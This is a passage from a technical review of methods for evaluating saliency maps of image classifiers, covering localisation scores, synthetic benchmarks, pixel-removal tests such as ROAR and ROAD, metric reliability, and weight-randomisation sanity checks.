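| The classifier relies on | Faithful map | Map that always outlines the object | Map that scatters at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | High score | High score | Low score |
| The background | Low score | High score | Low score |

A low score may mean that the classifier relies on the background or that the map is inaccurate, and a high score is as ambiguous as a high human rating. Replacing the background and checking whether the prediction changes would help show whether the classifier relies on it, but that tests the classifier's behaviour and needs no saliency map.

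Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran into this ambiguity with a brain-scan classifier that was 97.9% accurate. Two types of tumour, meningiomas and gliomas, filled similar shares of the image, but their method's median lift was 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and can cause swelling. The classifier may have used signs outside the annotated glioma, in which case a faithful map would score lower for showing them. This is plausible, but the scores would look the same if the maps were less accurate for gliomas.

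The same experiment shows that a low score can also come from a coarse map. Pituitary tumours covered, on average, less than one cell of the 8-by-8 grid in the network's deepest layer. In maps from that layer, the brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in only 7.3% of cases. Combining these maps with maps from a 30-by-30 layer of the same classifier raised the figure to 27.7%.

### Better localisation without a clear gain in faithfulness

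Some developers train classifiers to produce better explanations and cite higher localisation scores as evidence of success. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether such scores support a broader claim. They trained ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour, using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. One version had ordinary training, and the other had an additional objective that rewarded Grad-CAM maps that changed in the same way as the image when it was flipped or cropped. Neither version was trained on the tumour outlines.

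The researchers then compared localisation with three tests that remove or restore parts of the image in the order given by the map and record the classifier's response. Restoring important pixels should quickly raise the class probability, and deleting them should quickly lower it.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
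| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Restoring pixels (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deleting pixels (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose, but one removal test improved, one got worse and one did not change. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report localisation and faithfulness separately. The evidence is too weak to show that faithfulness stayed the same, since the differences in the removal tests are no larger than the variation between groups of patients. The experiment covered only one dataset, one network, one attribution method and one random seed. Still, it shows that training on a property of the maps can raise localisation scores substantially without clear evidence that the maps have become more faithful.

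The higher scores also do not establish that the classifier came to rely more on the tumours. Earlier work on these scans found that other parts of the image also indicate the tumour type, for example because of how the slices were selected. Both versions classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet less than 6% of the saliency fell on those tumours. Either the classifiers used other evidence, or Grad-CAM failed to show that they used the tumours.

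### Testing heatmaps against maps that ignore the classifier

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (*Explaining AI-Image Detection*, 2026) audited saliency maps for a classifier that detects AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. They wanted to know whether a map could serve as evidence when a platform rejects a photograph. The localisation tests used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region, each with a mask of the area the tool had been asked to change. They compared fifteen attribution methods with three control maps made without using the detector: random noise, a blob at the centre, and the output of an edge detector.

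They also blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the detector's score fell. The last column below shows how much further the score fell than with the random map.

| Map | Pointing game | Pixel average precision | Extra fall in the detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.075 | 0.170 | – |
| Centre | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.037 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Edges | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.015 (not distinguishable from zero) |
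| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.176 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.119 |
| Kuturin and colleagues' combined map | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.155 |

The edge map had the highest pointing game score of the maps that could be scored on every photograph. The researchers' own combined map had the highest pixel average precision, but the centre blob scored almost as high. Neither control was reliably better than random noise at finding regions that affected the detector. Integrated gradients was, although its localisation scores were among the lowest. Choosing a map by its localisation score could therefore mean choosing one that contains no information about the detector.

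Several features of this audit make localisation look worse than it might elsewhere. The developers built the detector for fully generated photographs, and it flagged only 75 of the 200 edited ones. Signs of AI generation can be spread across the whole frame, so there is less reason to expect a compact saliency map for them than for a gazelle. The masks were also imperfect. For one editing tool, about a third of the changed area typically lay outside the region it had been asked to change.

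The blurring test also has limits, because the ranking of attribution methods depended on the classifier as well as on the test. With an earlier version of the detector, some maps' advantage over the random map became a disadvantage when the researchers replaced regions with an average colour instead of blurring them. That detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did measurably better than the random one. With the later detector, twelve of the seventeen maps they compared with random noise did measurably better than it.

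### Images with known evidence

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by building images in which they know what evidence the classifier has to use. If a saliency map misses that evidence, the error is in the map rather than the classifier.

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI from computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and picks one of 28 possible answers. The correct region for this question is the sphere. The background contains no useful information, and a map that highlights every object scores poorly because different questions about the same scene have different answers. The benchmark has 39,761 questions of this kind and 100,000 that are more complex. The researchers had to define several alternative regions for the complex questions, because knowing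 how an image was made does not fully determine which pixels a network should use. For example, if a question asks how many objects are the same size as a brown sphere, the relevant region could be the sphere alone or also include the objects that match it.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) estimates how much each part of an object matters from the classifier itself. The dataset has 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because the birds are computer-drawn, the researchers can remove a part such as the beak, redraw the image and measure how far the logit for the correct species falls. They then check whether the saliency map gives more weight to the parts whose removal lowers the logit more. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the classifier was trained on.

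Hesse and colleagues estimate each part's importance separately, though they acknowledge that real classifiers need not process parts independently. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one may barely change the logit, so both may seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues also remove background objects one at a time and report the share whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. This share describes the classifier and doesn't depend on any attribution method.

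Another approach joins photographs of four different classes into a two-by-two grid and asks for a map of one class. The saliency should fall in the matching quarter. But in one grid shown in *Greedy PIG* (2023), three of the four photographs are of dogs (a schipperke, an otterhound and a Cardigan corgi), and fur in one quarter could be evidence for a breed in another. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that the whole grid can influence the score for each class, and proposes a stricter test, DiFull, which processes each quarter separately and gives each its own classification head. Saliency in the wrong quarter is then certainly an error, but because the network has been altered, the test no longer examines the classifier in its original form. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses DiFull alongside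 DiPart, a more natural version that only partly controls what can influence the score.

Researchers can also add a known cue to real images. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a procedure that reassigns labels so that the original content no longer predicts them well, then adds a local cue, such as a watermark, that predicts the new labels. A network that performs well must have used the added cue, so a faithful map should highlight it. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) compared models for which the relative importance of certain features was known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features.

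### From artificial images to photographs

The most recent benchmark of this kind also tests the metrics themselves. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each shape appeared on the same range of backgrounds, so the background could not help a network identify it, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers measured how closely each map matched the true shape, then compared this measurement with metrics that need no annotation. Their own new metric agreed with it best. On FunnyBirds, an existing metric did about as well, so the ranking differed slightly even between two artificial datasets.

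The annotated object may also not match the region the network uses. A network might distinguish a triangle from a circle by a single corner, and a faithful map of that corner would match the full shape poorly. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes and plan to add more kinds of objects and backgrounds. *AttributionLab* (2023) likewise concedes that its fully artificial setting may look primitive next to real datasets, but defends it as a laboratory for examining methods before people rely on them.

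Hesse and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they used real background photographs and textured body parts, because the networks learned to ignore these distractions. This is some evidence that realism matters less than one might fear. But the backgrounds in their images were random. In ordinary photographs, water helps to predict "duck", so a network can classify better by using it. An attribution method that performs well with random backgrounds may therefore behave differently on ordinary photographs.

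Failures on these benchmarks are therefore more informative than successes. If a method highlights regions that could not have affected the output, there is little reason to trust its maps of photographs. A method that succeeds has done so on simpler images, usually with a different network, so its maps of an ImageNet classifier may still be wrong. Its success is also little evidence of how robust the benchmark's networks are.

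## Scoring saliency maps by removing and restoring pixels

Removal tests compare a saliency map with the classifier's behaviour instead of with an annotated object. If the pixels that a map ranks highest matter to the prediction, replacing them should change the output more than replacing other pixels. A map that highlights the road under a car can therefore score well if the classifier relies on the road. Because the classifier needs a colour at every position, pixels can only be replaced, not removed, and the choice of replacement colour affects the result.

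### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for saliency maps alongside RISE. To compute the deletion score, a program blanks out all the image's pixels in steps, from most to least salient, and records the classifier's probability for the predicted class before the first step and after each one. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. A smaller area is better, because the probability should drop sharply early on if the map is faithful.

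For example, suppose the probability of "gazelle" starts at 0.8 and falls to 0 when all the pixels are gone. With half the pixels gone, it is 0.2 for one map and 0.6 for another. If we join the points with straight lines, the area under the first map's curve is ½ · (0.8 + 0.2)/2 + ½ · (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.3. The second map's area is 0.5, so the pixels ranked highest in the first map matter more to this classifier.

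Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the most salient pixels first. The probability should rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion but not for deletion. Restoring an oval region on a blank canvas creates sharp edges, which may lead the classifier to identify a balloon, and blurring avoids those edges. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps. The paper argues for deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image.

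### Retraining after removal

A photograph with half its pixels blanked out looks like nothing in the training set, so the classifier may fail because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels were important. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the images was still there.

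Their alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researchers compute a saliency map for every training and test image and replace the 10% of pixels ranked most important with the average colour. They then train a network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, with five new networks each time. The more accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores.

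An artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, shows why retraining can help. Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

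In ROAR's tests on photographs, input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation surprisingly did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

But ROAR tests a newly trained network, not the classifier that produced the maps. For the classifier that recognises cars by the road, a faithful map highlights the road, so ROAR removes the road from every image. The new network can learn to recognise the cars themselves, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model and that redundant information can hide a feature's importance. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds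 the key features of the dataset. ROAR also takes a lot of computation and cannot score an individual map.

### Filling the gaps less visibly

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from which pixels were removed. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a blank patch on the same side. The retrained network can use the patch's position to answer correctly, so accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

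Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on nothing but the masks, black-and-white images that mark which pixels an attribution method would remove. The network reached almost 80% accuracy for one method, against 85% for a network trained on the full images. They describe the problem with mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

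I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to detect in the altered image, but it vanishes if the fill makes the mask obvious, as a single fixed colour does.

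Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore uses a less conspicuous fill. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together as a system of linear equations. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot easily recognise the interpolated pixels.

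To check the effect, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With retraining, the correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 with a fixed colour to 0.61 with the new fill. Without retraining, the new fill gave a correlation of 0.58. The new fill also made rankings with and without retraining very similar (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders), so ROAD skips the retraining and evaluates one method in 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes. The two removal orders still disagree in places, but Rong and colleagues suggest perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

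### The advantage of blurred maps

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a classifier loses little information when scattered pixels are removed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. A retrained network was still 71% accurate when they removed half the pixels individually, but 28% accurate when they removed half the image as a single rectangle. The rectangle would have scored much better under ROAR, although neither method used any information about a classifier.

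This favours smooth maps, whose most salient pixels form solid regions. Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps slightly and repeated the tests on three datasets, with nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78, although some differences were small. In an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps also improved its ROAR result, bringing it level with Grad-CAM's.

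Blurring a map cannot add information about the classifier, because the blurring program has no access to the classifier. It might make existing information easier to use, for instance by gathering scattered specks into the region they came from, so a better score after blurring is not always spurious. However, Song and colleagues prove that a score can improve even when a map loses all its information about the classifier. In their example, an image has two pixels and the label depends only on the first. Some maps rank the first pixel higher and others the second, depending on which the classifier or the attribution method treats as important. If a program replaces all of them with one fixed map that ranks the first pixel higher, the maps contain no information about the classifier. But removing the top-ranked pixel now always destroys the evidence for the label, so the ROAR score improves.

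The same bias may explain part of the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

### Statistical reliability

Even a biased score could be useful if it were consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested for consistency with methods psychologists use to check questionnaires and aptitude tests. They treated each attribution method as a test and each image as a rater of that test. The experiment used one network, trained on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy, with four attribution methods and an edge detector as a control.

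The main metric was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in the classifier's output as a program changes more and more pixels. A higher value is better when the program changes the most important pixels first. A second metric, faithfulness, changes one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's saliency with the resulting fall in output. The researchers replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

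| Property | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater reliability | Whether the ranking of methods is the same from image to image | Krippendorff's α of 0.48 at best |
| Inter-method reliability | Whether different methods score well on the same images | Average correlations from 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | Whether different metrics agree about one method's maps | Correlations from 0.00 to 0.34 between faithfulness and AOPC |

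Krippendorff's α is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value, 0.48, came from AOPC with average-colour replacement, partly because the edge detector was easy to rank. Without the edge detector, α fell to 0.37, and it fell to 0.13 when random colours also replaced the average colour.

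The fill used for removed pixels and the order of removal also changed the overall rankings. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked best under one fill, and SHAP, a method based on game theory, ranked best under the other. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector, which uses no information about the network, shared the top places.

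Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable, not as a general finding. The averages over 10,000 images were very precise, so repeating the test with the same settings would give nearly the same overall ranking, but that ranking would be a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular image. High inter-method reliability is not clearly a good sign either. If every method scores well on the same images, the score may mostly reflect how easily the classifier's predictions on those images collapse.

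### Testing many metrics at once

Klein, Lüth and colleagues examined the disagreement on a much larger scale in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to images, 3D scans and point clouds, giving 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and dataset. Eleven of the metrics, including deletion, insertion and ROAD, aim to measure faithfulness. Six measure explanation stability, and three measure how simple a map is.

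For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks on different metrics varied less than random ranks would. On image data, the ranks usually passed this test for three methods, including expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. For four others, including occlusion and Score-CAM, they passed in only about 27% of cases. Failing the test doesn't always mean the metrics disagree, because a test on a handful of ranks can easily miss moderate agreement. But some ranks did differ sharply, with one method designed for vision transformers coming first of 17 on ROAD and sixteenth on another removal metric.

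Klein and colleagues recommend ranking methods on many metrics and reporting both the average rank and its spread, which makes it harder to pick whichever metric suits a new method. But averaging does not remove a bias that the metrics share, and several of the faithfulness metrics could share one because they involve removing pixels. The benchmark also compares attribution methods only with one another, so the top-ranked method may still be unfaithful.

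Much of this work relies on Quantus, an open-source toolkit that implements many of the metrics, including ROAD. Its developers also devised a way to test the metrics themselves, which *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) describes and uses. The test alters the image or the network's weights, either so slightly that a metric's results should barely change or so drastically that they should change a lot. For both slight and drastic alterations, the researchers check the metric's scores and the resulting ranking of attribution methods. They then average the four results, which gives a number from 0 to 1. A metric with a high average responds to drastic alterations and changes little after slight ones, but it may still favour blurred maps.

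### Comparing a map with its inverse

A removal score is hard to interpret alone. An area of 0.3 may be excellent for one image and ordinary for another, where almost any order of removal would do as well. Researchers often compare a map with a random one, but a single random map may happen to be unusually good or bad. Eiras-Franco and colleagues propose comparing it with its inverse, which has the same values in the opposite order. For a map with the values 0.1, −0.1, 9 and 4, the inverse is 4, 9, −0.1 and 0.1. They call the difference between the two scores the quality gap estimate:

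QGE = q(map) − q(inverse map)

Here q is any metric for which higher is better. A gap near zero suggests the order of the pixels hardly matters, and a negative gap suggests the map is worse than average.

The researchers tested the method on two small tabular datasets, where they could score every possible ranking of the features. The gap preserved the order of the original scores about as well as a comparison with more than six random maps, but took only as much computation as a comparison with one. On ImageNet, it was clearly better than a single random map when they removed patches of 32 by 32 pixels, but barely better when they removed single pixels. On small images of clothing, it raised the average of the four consistency results for a removal metric from 0.58 to 0.80. It made almost no difference to two localisation metrics.

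### Why the scores mislead when classifiers differ

All of these tests are easiest to interpret when the classifier stays fixed. The score then shows how quickly that classifier's output changes as a program replaces pixels, with a particular fill, in the order the map gives. Once the classifier changes too, the score also depends on how confident each classifier was to begin with. Suppose a program removes all the pixels from an image in two equal steps:

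| Classifier | Whole image | Half removed | All removed | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Less confident | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Suppose two classifiers assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to a class for the whole image, and each loses half its probability at the first deletion step and the rest at the second. The areas under their deletion curves are 0.45 and 0.25. A smaller deletion area is better, so the less confident classifier appears to have the better map. If insertion follows the same values in reverse, the areas are the same, but a larger area is now better, so the more confident classifier scores higher. It also scores higher if we measure the area between the deletion curve and its starting level. Dividing each area by the probability for the whole image gives 0.5 for both classifiers and removes the difference.

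Petsiuk and colleagues' results for two networks fit this pattern. With RISE, VGG-16 did better than ResNet-50 on deletion (0.098 to 0.108, where lower is better), but ResNet-50 did better on insertion (0.727 to 0.666). The same reversal occurred with the other three attribution methods they tried. They did not report the networks' average confidence, so this explanation is plausible but not certain. Deletion and insertion are also biased in comparisons between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

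Comparing a map with its inverse does not remove the effect of the classifier's starting probability. Suppose that removing the least salient half of the pixels first cuts each classifier's probability by a tenth, from 0.9 to 0.81 for the confident classifier and from 0.5 to 0.45 for the other. The areas for the inverse maps are then 0.63 and 0.35, which exceed the areas for the original maps by 0.18 and 0.10. These gaps are equal only after each is divided by the starting probability.

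Division is not always enough either. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two linear models that add up four features. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With every feature present, both models output 1, and each model's weights explain its output perfectly. Removing the features one at a time, from largest weight to smallest, gives an average fall from the original output of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores better only because its weight is concentrated on fewer features.

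Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for that model and input:

normalised score = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Possible scores range from 0.5 to 0.75 for the first model and from 0.35 to 0.90 for the second, so after rescaling to these ranges, both perfect explanations score 1. In experiments on text classifiers, this correction changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Checking every order is impossible for more than a few features, so the method also uses a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. Even this search would need more than a billion evaluations to order the individual pixels of a 224 by 224 image, so researchers would have to remove larger patches.

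A fair comparison would also need the same images, patches and attribution method for both classifiers, and a fill equally familiar to both. Training on masked images can make the fill more familiar, but it produces different classifiers from the ones being compared. When Eiras-Franco and colleagues did this for one of their small datasets, the new network was 80% accurate, compared with 99% for the original.

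Even with all these corrections, the score would measure how well an attribution method ranked the pixels for each classifier, not how robust the classifier is. Another pair of models from Edin and colleagues, each with two pairs of cues, illustrates this. The first model needs only one cue from each pair, so losing any single cue does not change its output. The second needs both, so losing one cue lowers its output by 0.3 or 0.7. The first model is more robust to missing evidence, but the largest average fall in output that any map could achieve is 0.6 for the first model and 0.925 for the second. After normalisation, the best maps for both models score 1. Removing one cue at a time and recording the output would show the difference in robustness without a saliency map.

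## Testing whether a saliency map depends on the trained model

Removal tests change only the image, whereas randomisation tests keep the same image and scramble the classifier's learned parameters to check whether the saliency map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the classifier learned, however neatly it outlines the object. Localisation metrics don't detect this fault, because an edge detector can score well on them without any access to the classifier.

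### The two tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two versions of this test. One, the parameter randomisation test, replaces a trained network's weights with random values, one layer or block of layers at a time, from the logits down towards the pixels. After each step, a program computes a new map for the same image and compares it with the original. This took 17 steps with Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. The researchers also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, which gave similar results.

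For the label randomisation test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network of the same design until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, so on new images it did no better than guessing. If an attribution method gives much the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map does not reflect how images relate to labels. An explanation of a diagnosis from a CT scan, for example, should change if the network is trained on randomly reassigned diagnoses.

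Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using three measures. Spearman rank correlation checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the maps patch by patch. The third measure, based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), correlates edge directions in the two maps. Identical maps score 1 on all three. Gradient maps of 50 photographs scored close to 0 against random noise.

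The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For a network that estimated children's bone age from X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, its guided backpropagation maps of handwritten digits changed but still highlighted most of the digit.

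The results for integrated gradients and for gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, were harder to interpret. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights of several blocks had been randomized. The rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. Even Grad-CAM's pass depended on the measure, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's.

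### Why guided backpropagation resembles an edge detector

A very small network shows how edges can appear in a map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues considered one that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ · wₖₘ

where the w's are the nine filter weights, and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. In a uniform region, the nearby ReLUs are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map. This happens even if the filter is random.

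Guided backpropagation keeps producing clean outlines in deeper networks, where the plain gradient becomes noisy. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, traced the difference to the fact that guided backpropagation discards negative gradients. Suppose a network has many random filters, each connected to the logit by a random weight. The filters that are active on an image patch all point slightly towards that patch, so their average resembles it. Guided backpropagation adds up only the filters with positive weights, which reconstructs the image patch by patch. The plain gradient also includes the filters with negative weights, so the patches cancel out.

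Nie and colleagues prove that, in a convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map approximates the input image regardless of which class it is meant to explain. A close match takes on the order of a thousand filters if each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, but the researchers found similar behaviour in a trained VGG-16, whose guided backpropagation map of a tabby cat stayed almost the same when they computed it for other, randomly chosen classes.

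### How preprocessing changes the verdict

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped develop. They examined results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which nearly 80% of a typical image is black. With a black baseline, those pixels score zero for any network, and the shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries are set to zero.

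When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the original and randomised maps fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from the image itself, because both maps include multiplication by each pixel's distance from the baseline. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit image also have a correlation of about 0.42 if we ignore their signs. With the signs kept, the correlation between the original and randomised maps was zero.

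Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the multiplication by the input. On an Inception network, this almost halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. The maps looked random from the third step of randomisation, whereas maps with the multiplication still showed the structure of the photograph. Yet the rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer's weights were randomised, so it did not reflect what a viewer would still recognise.

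These corrections weaken the claim that integrated gradients does not depend on the trained weights, but they apply less to the heatmaps people look at. If software displays absolute values, a viewer sees the outline of the digit or bird whether or not the network has learned anything. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately and agree that visualisation needs more work. Any assessment of integrated gradients should therefore specify how the map is displayed.

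### The choice of task

On MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the image. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it because it determines the label. The two maps can look alike even if both are accurate. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task confounds the test in this way, and that ImageNet photographs with one central object may do the same. They propose measuring the effect of training over several tasks t:

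Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map for image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained network. The weight P(t | x) is the probability of task t given image x. The original test used only the standard tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained network's correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, they joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph in each pair came from the five classes that determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the pairs to about 77% accuracy. For an untrained network, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs, but for the fine-tuned one it highlighted only the espresso. In a similar task with digits and added shapes, the method highlighted whichever object the network had learned to classify.

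This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. It also fits the proof by Nie and colleagues, which implies that an untrained network's map will show the whole image. However, Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps rather than similarity scores, and their tasks make the difference unusually easy to see. With an ordinary photograph of a bird, we still can't tell whether a guided backpropagation map shows the bird because the network used it or only because it was in the picture.

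Their results also show a weakness in the test. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass on the new tasks, so we can no longer use the test to choose between them.

### Similarity that should remain, and noise that scores well

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) challenges the assumption that a better saliency map changes more when the model's weights are randomized. Randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers intact until the end. If those layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomization. When the researchers randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still marked grass and water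 as unimportant.

Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider two equally large groups of units, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. They prove that if the next layer has random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit's positive response. In ResNets, skip connections carry signals around a layer unchanged. Scrambling one layer of ResNet-34 left the 1,000 logits strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

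The argument applies only to partly scrambled networks, so it does not justify a map that stays the same after the weights in every layer have been scrambled, as the X-ray's map did.

A separate problem lies in the similarity measures. Part of the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.001. A covariance of 0.04 gives about 0.80, and a covariance of zero gives about 0.01. A method that ignored the classifier and drew fresh random noise each time would therefore do extremely well. Speckled gradient maps get some of the same benefit, so a low SSIM may reflect noise and not sensitivity to the weights.

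Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than the plain gradient under randomisation, but better when the researchers covered important regions with blurred patches. This conflict is weaker evidence than it looks, since removal tests tend to penalise scattered maps like the gradient's. The researchers recommend using randomisation only to decide whether an effect is present, not to rank the methods that pass, and this recommendation does not depend on the conflict.

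### Attempts to repair the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried several repairs to this test, including scrambling the network's layers from input to output instead of from output to input. In either order, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first step, but the maps, including those from guided backpropagation, changed faster when scrambling began at the input. Both orders end with the same kind of fully scrambled network, so this difference comes from the intermediate steps. The ranking of attribution methods changed only slightly.

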